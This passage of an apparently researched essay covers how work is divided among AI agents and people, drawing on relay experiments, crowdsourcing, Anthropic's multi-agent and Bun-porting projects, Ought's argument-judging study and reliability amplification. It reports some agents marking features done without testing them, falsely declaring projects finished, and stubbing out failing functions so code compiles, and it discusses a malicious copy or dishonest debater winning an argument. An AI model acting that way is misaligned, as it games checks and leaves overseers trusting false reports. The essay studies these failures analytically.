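Long notes, however, did much less harm than in the relay. The full log made the opening prompt about 87,000 characters long, very roughly 15,000 words. A person reading 250 words a minute would need an hour, or six relay shifts, to read it, yet the models that received it needed the fewest events. Summaries reduced the total text for Qwen, but successors could cope without them. The prediction that long notes would hurt successors is the clearest example of one that fails because models read so fast.

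The notes had less effect on the final result. Neither summaries nor structured notes produced a statistically significant rise in the share of problems solved, either with Qwen or with Gemma, another model. In 61 of the 181 jobs the code was already correct, and the successor only had to avoid breaking it. In the 110 jobs where work remained, successors given only the files solved 14 to 24 per cent, and the best handover raised this to only 24 to 28 per cent. All three successors were small models that anyone can run, so stronger models might finish more. KC and Budathoki compare handovers with each other but not with an agent that carries on with its own work, a comparison the relay also lacked.

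Catching up also took time in a much larger project. *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* (2026) describes 16 agents that wrote a 100,000-line compiler over nearly 2,000 sessions, or about fifty lines of finished code per session. Anthropic reports that each agent began in a fresh environment and spent significant time finding its way around, especially when the project was large. The developer therefore told the agents to keep extensive instructions and progress files up to date. Unlike the relay's players, the agents also worked on common files at the same time.

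### When an empty context helps

In the relay, a change of player could bring new ideas, but it always took time. With models, a change may be needed because the old worker's performance has declined. Anthropic uses the term "context rot" for the finding that a model recalls information less accurately as its context window fills up. Some models also began to finish their work early when they seemed close to the limit, which Anthropic calls "context anxiety". This was so strong in Claude Sonnet 4.5 that compaction was not enough and the developers had to use full resets.

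*Is this machine playing?* (2026) describes a similar problem with an agent that could do whatever it wanted for tens of hours. With compaction alone, the agent became less active after a few hours and often fell into idle loops. Resetting it every hour helped. Five minutes before each reset, the agent received an automatic message to update its memory files. A similar warning would have been useful to the relay's players.

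In *When Are Parallel Subagents Effective for Coding?*, Lyu, Yin and Zhang (2026) come closest to testing a relay with a proper comparison. They took programs that a single agent had partly built for three hard tasks, including a compiler and a tool that displays the differences between files. They then either resumed the agent's conversation each time it stopped or had a new session with an empty conversation take over the code. The new sessions made faster early progress on all three tasks, with both generations of OpenAI's model that they tested. The resumed agent tended to keep making small edits to the same code without much improvement.

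This result is the opposite of what the relay would suggest, but it has limits. A faster start did not always lead to a better program, and Lyu and colleagues report a clearly higher final score for the fresh sessions only on the file-comparison tool, with the newer model. They had also picked tasks on which a single agent passed only about half the hidden tests. Every session could run a finished copy of the program it was rebuilding and compare the outputs, so a fresh session could find out what was wrong without relying on anyone's notes. The relay's players had only the website, which showed them whether their final answer was right.

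Anthropic's experience suggests that the benefit depends on the model. When it moved from Sonnet 4.5 to Claude Opus 4.5, the agents no longer finished early, and its *Scaling Managed Agents* says the resets "had become dead weight". Anthropic then ran the agents as one continuous session with compaction, a design that InfoQ (2026) reported in April. With Opus 4.6, the agent that wrote the code worked coherently for over two hours, even without the instruction to build one feature at a time.

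These findings do not necessarily conflict. The whole Anthropic run lasted about four hours, whereas Lyu and colleagues let their agents work for up to 20. One developer judged Anthropic's results by using the finished applications, and there is no score to compare. Better models may postpone the point at which a fresh worker does better, and longer jobs may still reach it.

### Notes that mislead

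Even a successor that reads quickly can inherit mistaken ideas. The relay's players crossed out old ideas for this reason, and Goldhaber pointed to a related experiment in which people passed on strategies for using a tool. Being given a theory of why the tool worked could make the next person do worse, perhaps because they stopped experimenting too soon.

Agents also have trouble with outdated notes. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) mentions a skill-library guide with three inconsistent counts, and a checking program whose description misstated how many rules it applied. It also lists two 2026 experiments with null or conflicting results on whether instruction files help agents. KC and Budathoki guarded against bad notes by telling each successor to treat them as historical evidence and check the files first, so their good results for notes come from agents told to be sceptical.

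Notes can also fail by leaving something out. A summary has to drop details before anyone knows which ones will matter, and Anthropic warns that this can lose "subtle but critical context". Its *Scaling Managed Agents* design keeps the complete log outside the context window, so an agent can reread, for example, the events just before a particular action. Someone with ten minutes would not have had time to do this, but an agent reads fast enough to use a short summary most of the time and consult the log when the summary is not enough.

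According to a third party's summary of Anthropic's November post, under the title *Effective Harnesses for Long-Running Agents*, later sessions sometimes saw the progress so far and wrongly declared the whole project finished. This failure has no parallel in the relay, where the website determined when a problem was solved. A list of features with a pass mark for each gives the next session a firmer basis than an impression for judging what is done. The list only works if the marks are accurate, and according to the same summary, agents often marked features as complete without testing them from end to end.

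Newer models seem to need fewer notes. Anthropic's *The new rules of context engineering for Claude 5 generation models* (2026) recommends a short file that warns about the project's peculiarities and leaves out whatever an agent can see for itself. Further instructions can sit in separate files until an agent needs them. It also mentions contradictory instructions, such as one to leave suitable documentation and another not to add comments. The models usually worked out what the user wanted, but had to think harder. Tidying up is still useful. Anthropic now describes a process it calls "dreaming", which helps Claude organise its memory and correct mistakes, much as some relay players spent their shifts cleaning up the document.

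### Bugs that outlast the worker who made them

The third prediction held up best, at least for agents without good tests. Near the end of the compiler project, Anthropic found that the agents frequently broke existing functions when they added new ones. The developer responded with a system that automatically tested every change and enforced stricter rules so that new work could not break old code.

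Reading speed does not solve this problem by itself. In one of the harness experiments, a single agent built a video game maker that looked reasonable at first. When the developer tried to play a game, the characters appeared but did not respond to input. The connection between two parts of the code was broken, and nothing on screen showed where. The agent could have read all its code in a moment, but it had not tried the game as a player would.

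A test can spare the next worker the need to understand everything. In the 41-player chain, someone could have had the program count only the ten-digit numbers with the required property. There is exactly one, 9876543210, because the only other candidate begins with zero. The faulty program would have returned zero, and the players would have known within seconds that it failed on the simplest case. Anthropic now suggests that a detailed test suite can serve as a project's specification, which gives a new session instructions it can run.

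Someone still has to think of the right test, which may require an understanding of the whole problem that a worker can't gain in a short shift. Any session in these projects could open every file, an advantage that workers would not have under the factored cognition hypothesis. A worker that sees only its own subtask can run the tests that come with it but has little basis for noticing that one is missing.

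## Which tasks divide into independent parts

Anthropic's research feature did well on a request to name every board member of the information technology companies in the S&P 500. An orchestrator can give each subagent a few companies. A subagent looking up one company's directors does not need to know what the others have found, and it only has to return a list of names. Designing a new camera is much harder to divide, because the size of the lens affects the body, the weight and the price.

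The board-member task divides well because its parts hardly depend on one another and little information has to pass between them. The orchestrator can also describe each part before anyone starts on it. Engineers call the place where two parts meet an interface. An interface is narrow if a worker on one side needs to know very little about the other.

Dependencies matter more as the pieces get smaller. A job with n parts has n(n − 1)/2 pairs that might interact, which is 45 pairs for ten parts and 4,950 for a hundred. If one pair in ten interacts, a worker with one of ten parts has to keep track of about one other part, while a worker with one of a hundred has to keep track of about ten in a tenth of the time. A good division avoids this by putting the boundaries where few parts interact.

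### Following a fixed plan

Amazon's Mechanical Turk is an online market where people do small tasks for small payments. In a February 2010 survey of 13,449 groups of tasks there, the most common payment was three cents. Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University built CrowdForge in 2011 to test whether such workers could produce something more complicated. It used three kinds of tasks. In partition tasks, a worker divides a job; in map tasks, workers do the same step for each part; and in reduce tasks, a worker combines the results.

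The first test was an encyclopedia article about New York City. One worker wrote an outline with headings such as "History" and "Geography". Other workers each found one fact for a heading, and another worker turned each heading's facts into a paragraph. The software put the paragraphs one after another. An average article took 36 subtasks. For comparison, the researchers paid eight people about the same amount to each write a whole article alone, and asked 15 other workers to rate each article.

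| | Groups | Single workers | Simple English Wikipedia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of articles | 5 | 8 | 1 |
| Average payment per article | $3.26 | $3.05 | – |
| Average length | 658 words | 393 words | – |
| Average rating out of 5 | 4.01 | 3.75 | 3.95 |

The groups did slightly better and their articles varied less in quality, although no member wrote more than a paragraph. With only 13 articles, the difference in ratings was borderline statistically significant. The comparison may also partly measure motivation, since someone paid three dollars for a whole article has little reason to write a long one.

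An encyclopedia article divides almost ideally into independent parts, because a section on history barely affects one on transport. But every section depends on the outline, and in one of the five group articles a bad outline spoiled the later work. To improve the outlines, the researchers had twenty workers write outlines for an article on the Gulf of Mexico oil spill, then had twenty others each merge three of these into a new one. In direct comparisons, raters preferred the merged outlines 61 per cent of the time.

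In a second test, workers made a table comparing cars for a suburban family. One worker listed criteria such as safety, another listed cars, and filling in each cell was a separate job. The table took 54 tasks and cost $3.70. The researchers could not get anyone to make such a table alone, even for more money. Division helped here because people would not accept the larger job, a problem that does not arise with language models.

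The hardest test was to turn a paper from the journal *Science* into a news story. The paper was about how social influence determines which songs become popular. Few workers would read all of it, but a worker who saw only part might miss the point. Two professional journalists therefore helped the researchers identify the usual parts of such a story, such as the opening, the methods and a quotation from an expert. The final plan had 31 subtasks, used 262 contributions from workers and cost about $100.

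Raters gave the openings between 1.25 and 6.25 points out of 7, but no description of the research got more than 4.4. The openings were probably easier because the workers could use the paper's abstract, which already summarised the whole paper. To describe an experiment, a worker had to read all of it. None of the workers mentioned an important finding of the paper, that it was highly unpredictable which songs would become popular. The paper's first author said that many real reporters had missed this too, so dividing the task may not have caused the omission.

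### When the workers make the plan

CrowdForge's workers chose the headings, but the researchers decided which steps to take and in what order. The factored cognition hypothesis requires workers throughout the tree to divide the tasks they receive. Turkomatic, a system from 2012, came closer by letting the crowd plan the work.

According to 1Cademy's research notes, *Crowdsourcing Workflows*, workers who planned without input from the requester, the person who wanted the work done, had only a limited understanding of what the requester wanted. Tasks succeeded when requesters stepped in and edited the plan. Some workers joined a job that earlier workers had already taken in the wrong direction, and a few of them emailed the researchers to suggest improvements. A worker deep in an HCH tree could not do that, and might not see enough of the plan to notice the problem.

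The Knowledge Accelerator (2016) was meant to work without anyone who understood the whole job. Campus Technology's *Research Project Mixes Humans and Machines for Better Crowdsourcing* (2016) explains that complex work can fail if the main person overseeing it leaves, and that adding more overseers tends to create bottlenecks. The prototype combined what workers had found so far and used it to create new assignments, so the plan could change as the work went on.

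A plan fixed at the start cannot do this. Retelny, Valentine and Bernstein (2018) argue in *No Workflow Can Ever Be Enough* that workflows constrain complex work. The best plan also depends on what the requester wants. *Designing LLM Chains by Adapting Techniques from Crowdsourcing Workflows* (2023), which analysed 107 papers, has the designer choose the goal first. If the goal is creative variety, for example, it can help to have several workers do the same task separately. For a list of board members, that would mostly be a waste unless the requester wanted to check for mistakes.

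### Wentworth's argument about interfaces

John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, argues that good divisions are scarce. His essay *Interfaces as a Scarce Resource* opens with a story by the design writer Don Norman about a fridge with two temperature controls, one for the freezer and one for fresh food. A person can set each control independently if it affects only its own compartment. But if the compartments share a cooling system, the person has to understand how that system works before adjusting either control, even if the controls are clearly labeled as separate.

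Wentworth accepts that some problems divide well, and gives production lines and competitive markets as examples. But he claims that people find it hard to discover a good division for a problem that nobody has divided before. Anyone who could do so reliably could make a lot of money, which suggests that it is not easy. An alignment plan based on division would also have to divide a very large number of subproblems, and a single one that people cannot split without missing something crucial could make the plan fail.

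If each of a plan's 100 subproblems had an independent 99 per cent chance of dividing cleanly, all of them would do so only 37 per cent of the time. But an orchestrator can give a subproblem that doesn't divide cleanly to a single subagent, so the plan fails only if that subproblem is too big for any one worker. Such subproblems would be common if the workers were people with ten minutes each, and much rarer if they were models that can do many hours of human work. The low chance of dividing everything cleanly is therefore a much stronger argument against trees of weak overseers than against a few copies of a strong model.

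Wentworth also argues that delegation cannot supply the knowledge needed to judge the answers. Someone who knows too little about a subject to tell an expert from a convincing fraud cannot solve the problem by asking a third person, because they would have to know whether to trust that person too. Even when the expert is honest, much of the relevant information can get lost. A business owner who hires a lawyer to draft a contract may leave out an important fact because only a lawyer would see that it matters. Wentworth expects that an owner who was also a legal expert would usually get a much better contract.

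That is plausible, but it sets a high standard. The owner and the lawyer may still produce a better contract than the owner could alone, and the amplification scheme needs only that kind of improvement each round. Wentworth also treats Ought's relay as confirmation that people divide problems badly, although the relay did not test self-contained subtasks.

### Choosing the next question

People often cannot list the parts of a problem before they have solved some of them. Suppose you are looking for a present for a friend and start by listing things she could use for her hobby. You then realise she would choose better equipment than you would. So you look instead for something she likes but knows less about, which is a task you could hardly have given anyone at the start.

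An analysis of HCH makes this into a simple model. It assumes that each question adds a fixed fraction c to a person's understanding, because people who understand more ask better questions. If understanding starts at 1, then after t questions it is

f(t) = (1 + c)ᵗ

Suppose c is 0.1 and a worker in the tree has time for twenty questions. The worker's understanding then rises to about 6.7. A person thinking alone for a long time might spend only a few seconds on each question and gain a thousandth as much from it as the worker does. They would reach 6.7 after about 19,000 questions, or 16 hours at three seconds each, and, unlike the worker, could then keep going.

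The numbers are invented and real progress is much less smooth, but the model illustrates why good answers to subquestions may not be enough. The worker could ask someone else which question to ask next. But to choose well, that person would need much of the understanding the worker has built up, which the worker would have to write down.

An orchestrator that keeps its context avoids much of this difficulty. But Anthropic says the orchestrator in its research system had to wait for each batch of subagents to finish. It could not redirect them while they worked, and one slow subagent could hold up the whole system.

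### Would shared goals solve the problem?

Much of Wentworth's evidence comes from companies. Wei Dai, another writer on alignment, questioned whether it applies to HCH, where the workers are copies of one person and so have the same goals. Economic theories of why large firms exist and why markets are inefficient assume that people have different interests. Without that assumption, Dai said, most of the inefficiencies would disappear from the theories, and it would be puzzling that people work in large hierarchies instead of trading as independent contractors.

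Wentworth replied that people with the same goals still lack information about one another's work. Another participant gave an example from a shared house early in the COVID-19 pandemic. The residents spent hours each week negotiating rules about takeaway food and walks with friends. They then agreed that each person could do as they liked but would pay the house a dollar for every one-in-a-million chance of infection. This greatly reduced the negotiation. The residents had trusted one another to be honest all along, but had found it hard to work out how much risk each activity posed to everyone else.

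The example shows that shared goals do not remove all the overhead of working together, but what remains may be tolerable. Dai pointed out that HCH has, in theory, unlimited free labour to handle it. He still doubted that HCH would work, partly for other reasons. His point also does not apply to a company that pays for every token its subagents use.

A more practical advantage of copies over employees is that a developer can work out a careful procedure once and give it to every copy, whereas a company has to teach each new employee. Wentworth accepted this point and said that if proposals for divided work depend on such procedures, the procedures should be central to the proposals and researchers should test them on people now.

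### What successful companies prove

Some participants thought Wentworth was ignoring the obvious success of large organisations. One said that among companies backed by the start-up investor Y Combinator, a company's price when it is sold or goes public rises roughly in line with its number of employees, and that nearly all those worth more than $100 million have over a hundred staff. Wentworth answered that companies may hire more people because they are successful, and noted that Instagram had 13 employees when Facebook bought it for a billion dollars.

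Another participant guessed, from a handful of mostly software projects, that a team's output grows with the square root of its size. A hundred people would then produce only ten times as much as one person, or a tenth as much each, though that may be worthwhile if the work is urgent. Companies that hire many people have also usually chosen problems that many people can work on, so their success is weak evidence about problems in general.

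An engineer who had worked on many design teams gave an account that fits both sides. He said ten people can design a better device than any one of them could, but only if they constantly explain things to each other, so that their knowledge overlaps a great deal. Sometimes the best fix for a laser problem is a different algorithm, and nobody will find it unless one person understands both lasers and algorithms. He expected the project to fail if a hundred people each spent a tenth as much time on it.

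On this account, the achievements of companies support division of labour only among people who share a lot of context.

### Searching many places at once

Anthropic reported in June 2025 that its orchestrator–subagent system outperformed Claude Opus 4, the orchestrator's model, working alone by 90.2 per cent on an internal test of research tasks. The gain is relative, so a rise from 20 points to about 38 would produce this figure. When asked to find board members, the single agent searched slowly, one step at a time, and failed to find the answer.

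A single agent used about four times as many tokens as a chat, and the multi-agent system used about 15 times as many. Anthropic also found that the number of tokens alone explained 80 per cent of the variation in results on BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure information on the web, and says that multi-agent systems work mainly because they help to use enough tokens. The 90.2 per cent gain therefore combines the effect of dividing the work with the effect of doing more of it, and only a comparison with equal token use could separate them.

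Early versions divided the work badly. The orchestrator wrote vague briefs and sometimes started 50 subagents for a simple request, and agents distracted each other with too many updates. The developers then added rules for dividing the work. Under these rules, finding a simple fact takes one agent and three to ten tool calls, while complex research may take more than ten subagents with clearly separate responsibilities. As in the news story experiment, people with experience of the task supplied part of the plan.

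Anthropic warned that multi-agent systems were a poor fit for tasks in which all the agents need the same context or the parts depend on each other in many ways. It said most coding tasks had fewer parts that agents could do in parallel than research tasks did, and agents were not yet good at coordinating in real time. For example, if one subagent writes a program's calendar and another writes its booking page, they may choose different date formats. Both parts can pass their own tests and still fail when the orchestrator combines them.

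### Porting Bun

A year later, a much larger coding project succeeded with many agents. Sumner (2026) describes in *Rewriting Bun in Rust* how he moved Bun, a widely used tool for building and running JavaScript programs, from the programming language Zig to Rust. Rust's compiler catches many of the memory errors that had been causing crashes and leaks. Bun had 535,496 lines of Zig, excluding comments.

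About 50 workflows ran over 11 days, with up to 64 instances of Claude at once. Each workflow repeated a cycle, such as translating a file, having two other instances look for mistakes, and fixing what they found. The new version passed all of Bun's tests on every platform, and the model use would have cost around $165,000 at public prices. Sumner estimates that three engineers who knew the code well would have needed about a year to do the same work.

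Sumner works for Anthropic, which bought Bun in December 2025, and he mostly used a pre-release version of Claude Fable 5. The one-year estimate is his own. Willison (2026), a software developer, found some outside evidence that the result works. His copy of Claude Code, which runs on Bun, contained the names of 563 Rust source files.

The job was unusually easy to divide because the old program was already split into 1,448 Zig files, and workers could see from each one exactly what the new file had to do. Sumner kept the same architecture and asked for a mechanical translation, so workers did not have to invent new interfaces between the files.

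Some questions still affected every file, and two workers might have answered them differently. Sumner therefore spent about three hours discussing with Claude how to express Zig's patterns in Rust, and Claude wrote the results in a guide for all the other instances. The Pragmatic Engineer's *What can we learn from Bun’s rapid Rust rewrite with AI?* describes this intense preparation as the project's first step. Other instances compiled a second document about how long the program needs to keep each piece of data in memory. Sumner then tried the process on three files before starting on the rest. The guide is an example of a procedure that a developer can write once and give to every instance.

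The tests also helped, because each failing test gave some instance a well-defined problem to work on. Bun's developers had written them in TypeScript, so the same tests, with over a million individual checks, could check both the old version and the new one. Two days after the first full run on the project's test servers, the number of failing test files had fallen from 972 to 23.

### Where the port was hard to divide

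The old code lacked some of the boundaries that the new version needed. Zig had compiled Bun as a single unit, but Sumner wanted about a hundred separate packages so that the Rust version would compile faster. Rust does not allow packages to depend on each other in a circle, because it would have no package to compile first. Sumner calls these circular dependencies the trickiest kind of compiler error in the project.

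One workflow decided where the affected code belonged, and another moved it. The move revealed about 16,000 more errors, which were much easier to divide up because the compiler could list them by package and file. The hardest part was finding a new way to divide the project, as Wentworth's argument would predict. But the models could examine the whole program, and they did find a workable division.

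Vague instructions caused trouble here too. When told to get all the packages to compile, instances replaced functions that had errors with empty ones. They also interfered with each other's changes in the shared repository. Sumner watched the workflows for most of the 11 days and had Claude change the instructions when something went wrong, much as Turkomatic's requesters had to edit the crowd's plans.

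The port introduced 19 known faults, all of which the team later fixed. Most came from code that looks the same in both languages but behaves differently. One came from a temporary value that stayed in the code. The old program stored long file names in blocks of 2,048, but the new code used blocks of 64 until a later phase could supply the right size. This reduced the number of names Bun could hold from 8.4 million to about 270,000, and some real projects exceeded the limit and crashed. The correct size depended on how other code used the block, and the million checks in the tests had not caught the mistake.

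The port is weak evidence about new programs, which have no old files to translate and no complete set of tests. The same is true of other large coding experiments. The 16 agents that wrote a C compiler were implementing a language defined decades earlier, and the agents that Lyu and colleagues studied could run a finished copy of the program they were rebuilding. Bun's original design came mostly from one person. Sumner wrote the first version by himself in a year, and even that began as a line-by-line port of part of another program.

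## Checking the parts and combining them

Bun's developers could run a million checks on the finished port. Most of the tasks that the alignment proposals address have no such tests, so other workers have to judge the parts, and some rule has to combine their judgments into a verdict on the whole. In *Evaluating Arguments One Step at a Time* (January 2020), Ought tested whether people can evaluate an argument this way when each person sees only one step of it.

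### Judging film reviews one step at a time

An expert read a randomly chosen review by the film critic Roger Ebert and wrote a claim about it, such as that the film takes a progressive stance on gender relations. The expert had to be at least 90 per cent confident either that the claim was true or that it was false. In both cases, the expert then argued that the claim was true, using subclaims and supporting each one with quotations from the review. A second expert, who had also read the review, added quotations meant to undermine each step.

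Every claim came in three versions. At depth 0 the judges saw only the claim, and at depth 1 they also saw quotations for and against it. Depth 2 added subclaims between the claim and the quotations, which divided the judging into 4.2 steps on average. Each depth-2 judge saw one of these steps and did not see the review. Some judges read a subclaim with its quotations and estimated how likely it was to be true. Others assumed that all the subclaims were true and estimated how likely the main claim was to be true as a result.

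Ought collected 2,722 judgments on 49 claims, 24 true and 25 false, with at least four judges per step. It combined them by a weakest-link rule, which accepts a claim only if every step passes. A step passes if a chosen percentile of its judges' estimates exceeds a chosen threshold. For example, if four judges answer 10, 20, 30 and 40 per cent, the 25th percentile is 17.5 per cent, and the step fails at a threshold of 50 per cent.

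The researchers cared most about precision, the share of accepted claims that are true. For each depth they looked for the settings that accepted the most true claims while keeping precision above 80 per cent.

| | Depth 0 | Depth 1 | Depth 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| True claims accepted | 2 of 25 | 9 of 25 | 10 of 24 |
| False claims accepted | 0 of 26 | 2 of 26 | 1 of 25 |
| Precision | 1.00 | 0.82 | 0.91 |
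| Recall (share of true claims accepted) | 0.08 | 0.36 | 0.42 |
| Accuracy (share of all verdicts that were right) | 0.55 | 0.65 | 0.69 |

The columns for depths 0 and 1 include two claims that the main analysis leaves out. Rejecting every claim would give an accuracy of 0.51. The depth-0 judges were only guessing but scored 0.55 because the researchers chose the settings after seeing the data. This probably raised the other two scores too.

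Judges were right about 34 of 49 claims at depth 2 and 33 of 51 at depth 1, and Ought does not claim that these results differ. Some depth-2 judges could also read more text. The experiment suggests that people can judge some claims from a few short quotations, but it is weak evidence that dividing an argument further helps.

The results also depended heavily on the settings. The best settings for depth 2 were the 1st percentile and a threshold of 23, so a very low estimate from one judge on one step could be enough to reject a claim. With the 25th percentile and a threshold of 50, precision fell to 0.60 and accuracy to 0.59, and with the median and a threshold of 75, accuracy was 0.55. Judges disagreed widely about the same step and tended to believe what they read. Their average estimate for most false claims was above 50 per cent, which may be why the most sceptical judge was so useful.

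### Evidence that is missing or spread out

The researchers looked at individual trees to find out what went wrong. Using the 25th percentile and a threshold of 50, nine false claims had passed and twelve true ones had failed.

In eight of the nine cases, the judges had missed that part of the claim was unsupported. For example, one claim was that a reviewer was glad a film's political statement had spread around the world despite a ban in China. The subclaims established that the review stressed the film's politics and that the reviewer was excited about its spread. But the reviewer was excited about the film's artistic treatment of history. The second expert could not point this out because they could reply only with quotations, which can't show that something is absent.

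In other cases the evidence was there but spread through the text. One false claim was that a film is about high-school activists. The supporting quotations called the characters "kids" and "brats", by which the reviewer meant immature adults. The review contained several clues to their age, such as that one of them had finished college, but the second expert had only 200 characters and a whole review may have 5,000. Ought describes the problem with conditional probabilities, where S is the claim, q the quotation and t the full text:

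P(S | q) > 0.6, but P(S | q, t) < 0.1

This also made true claims harder to support. A reviewer may write two paragraphs about scenes that make a film avant-garde without using the word. Ambiguous or indirect evidence contributed to six of the twelve rejections of true claims. The judges' narrow view was not the only cause, since the experts' own mistakes in writing claims and choosing evidence contributed to eight.

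Ought suggested building larger trees and letting the second expert write explanations. The explanations would probably help with missing evidence, and larger trees might help with scattered context. But Ought's own staff had written these claims to suit small trees, and a larger tree also has more steps at which a judge can go wrong.

### The arithmetic of the weakest link

Suppose a true claim has four sound steps, and a different judge checks each step and is right 90 per cent of the time. All four steps pass with probability 0.9⁴, or about 66 per cent, so the weakest-link rule rejects about a third of true claims. A false claim with one bad step passes only if its judge misses the flaw and the other three judges approve their steps, which happens with probability 0.1 × 0.9³, or about 7 per cent. The rule therefore rejects most false claims but also many true ones. Ought's best settings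 for depth 2 gave the same pattern.

More judges per step help a great deal if they make their mistakes independently. If each is right with probability p, a majority of three is right with probability

p³ + 3p²(1 − p)

which is 97.2 per cent for p = 0.9. Four steps then all pass about 89 per cent of the time. In a tree with forty sound steps, single judges would pass everything only 1.5 per cent of the time and majorities of three 32 per cent, but majorities of seven would manage 90 per cent. Ten times as many steps need only a little over twice as many judges on each.

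Now suppose that 5 per cent of steps mislead every judge, and that the judges err independently on the rest, so that each is still right 90 per cent of the time overall. Majorities of three then judge all four steps correctly only 79 per cent of the time. Adding more judges cannot raise this above 0.95⁴, or 81 per cent, and with forty steps the limit is 13 per cent.

### Copies make the same mistakes

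An orchestrator will often get a second opinion by asking another copy of the same model, which helps less if the copies make similar errors. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (Fortuna and Bertalanič, 2026) measured this similarity using 529 Fermi problems, which ask for rough estimates of quantities that are hard to know exactly. Fifteen models gave about 2.5 million answers in total. Across questions, the errors of two answers from the same model had a correlation of 0.906, compared with 0.591 for answers from different models.

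A standard formula turns a correlation ρ between N answers into the number of independent answers that would be equally useful:

N_eff = N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ)

With a correlation of 0.906 between copies, thirty answers provide as much information as 1.1 independent ones. Averaging thirty answers reduced the typical model's error by 1.7 per cent. If the copies had been unbiased on each question, averaging would have reduced it by 74 to 79 per cent.

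The copies had not influenced one another, but on any given question they all tended towards the same wrong answer. Their remaining errors were uncorrelated. Three rounds of debate reduced the spread of their estimates by 93 per cent but did not change the shared error. An orchestrator may therefore learn very little from subagents that agree after a discussion. These models were fairly small, but *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that more accurate models tend to share more of their errors, as do models from the same developer.

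Using different models helps less than it would if their errors were independent. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) had nine models from seven families decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The answer chosen by most of 100 people counted as correct. By the formula above, the nine models were worth 2.18 independent votes. Their majority vote was right 72.0 per cent of the time, compared with 71.8 per cent for the best single model and about 94 per cent predicted for independent voters. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, compared with fewer than one predicted for independent voters.

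The same pattern appears with other kinds of question. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), 98.4 per cent of the questions were answered correctly by at least one of 15 models, but a majority vote scored 84.3 per cent and the best single model 90.5. Models that got a question wrong picked the same wrong option 87 per cent of the time. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared three models' forecasts and found an average error correlation of 0.77, whereas 0.1 to 0.3 is typical for human forecasters. The disagreement among Ought's judges may therefore have been partly an advantage, although they too shared a weakness, which was failing to notice missing evidence.

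None of these experiments had models check individual steps of a longer argument. The steps in a good division should be easier than the original question, and copies of a model may share fewer errors on easy steps.

### Reliability amplification

Amplification can make failures more common as a side effect. If ten nodes must all behave well and each fails 1 per cent of the time, the group fails almost 10 per cent of the time, and further rounds make this worse. Christiano proposed a scheme to counteract this by making groups of copies more reliable. The scheme has to handle questions with many acceptable answers, where a simple majority vote may not work.

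Christiano therefore replaces each node with three copies. They talk for a while, each proposes an action, and each votes for all the proposals it approves of. The group picks at random among the proposals with the most votes. If a copy fails with probability ε, at least two of the three fail with probability about 3ε², which is 0.03 per cent when ε is 1 per cent. A single failure is much more likely, at about 3ε, so the scheme works only if the two sound copies can recognise the bad proposal more often than chance. Otherwise, a random choice would pick it a third of the time, and the group would be no more reliable than one copy.

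In the best case they always can. A tree of ten such groups then fails with probability of about 30ε² (10 × 3ε²), which is lower than ε when ε is below one in thirty. If ε starts at 1 per cent, one round lowers the failure rate to 0.3 per cent and a second lowers it to about 0.03 per cent, even though each round makes the tree bigger.

This can fail in several ways. Suppose there are 99 good answers and one bad one, and each copy picks one at random. If copies with different good answers cannot agree on any of them, the group has no way to reject the bad answer, and the failure rate stays at 1 per cent. In a long task, a copy may start a plan that only it understands, so the others could not take over if it failed later. They would need a shared written plan clear enough for any of them to continue. A malicious copy that is much cleverer than the other two could also win the discussion.

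The scheme also doesn't protect against inputs that mislead every copy, a problem Christiano left to security amplification. The measurements of shared errors suggest that such inputs are common for ordinary mistakes, and voting can raise the failure rate on them. If a question makes each copy fail 60 per cent of the time, a majority of three fails 65 per cent of the time, and a majority of a very large group fails almost always.

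### A million steps without an error

Voting can work very well when the steps suit it. Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) used it on the Towers of Hanoi puzzle in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*. The player has to move a stack of disks from one of three pegs to another, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. This takes 2ᴰ − 1 moves with D disks, so their 20-disk version takes 1,048,575. At one mistake per thousand moves, an unchecked chain of workers would make about a thousand mistakes.

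Their system, called MAKER, gives every move to new instances of GPT-4.1 mini, a small OpenAI model. An instance receives the overall strategy, the positions of the disks and the previous move, and returns the next move and the new positions. Instances keep answering the same step until one answer has k more votes than any other. If each is right with probability p, and all the wrong answers agree (the worst case), the right answer wins with probability

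1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)ᵏ)

For p = 0.999 and k = 3, a step goes wrong about once in a billion times, so the whole puzzle is solved about 99.9 per cent of the time. With k = 2, it would be solved about 35 per cent of the time. The lead required grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps, so much longer tasks need only a few more votes per step. The method depends on small steps. If each instance made 10,000 moves, the expected cost would be more than ten thousand times as high, because very few instances would get every move right.

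Meyerson and colleagues chose k = 3, and the system made all the moves without an error. In a trial on 10,000 steps, two runs had never failed on the same step. But in the full run, a few steps had much higher error rates for no apparent reason, and one took 18 rounds of voting. The system limited such shared errors by discarding answers that were badly formatted or longer than 750 tokens, since both suggested that the instance's reasoning had gone wrong.

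Voting cannot supply knowledge that every copy of the model lacks. It probably helped more here than on Fermi problems because the model knew how to make each move and only occasionally slipped.

MAKER is also the closest anyone has come to running a tree of narrow nodes at this scale. Twenty disks have 3²⁰ possible arrangements, or about 3.5 billion, only somewhat above Christiano's stricter limit of 10⁸ inputs. But MAKER had advantages that someone choosing between two transit designs would lack. The researchers divided the task themselves, knowing in advance what a step was and how many there would be, and they included a strategy that solves the puzzle in every prompt. The disk positions contain everything the next worker needs to know about the work so far, and each step has one right answer that a program can compare letter by letter.

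MAKER shows that models can reliably carry out one program, but not that they can find it. Meyerson and colleagues make a similar distinction between insight and execution, and say that they tested only execution. In preliminary experiments, other agents proposed and voted on ways to split up the multiplication of large numbers. The researchers call the results promising, though multiplication also has a well-known method.

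### Arguments in which no one can find the flaw

All these methods assume that a judge who looks at a bad step has a fair chance of recognizing it as bad. In *Debate update* (2020), Barnes and Christiano described arguments for which this assumption fails, which they called obfuscated arguments. They had asked people to debate physics questions in front of a judge who knew less physics. The debater with the wrong answer could often build an argument that had to contain a mistake, although neither debater could find it. The honest debater could say only that each step had a small chance of being wrong.

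They give a recipe in formal logic. To defend a false claim F, the debater picks some statement A that has a 50 per cent chance of being true, and asserts two things:

1. A
2. A implies F

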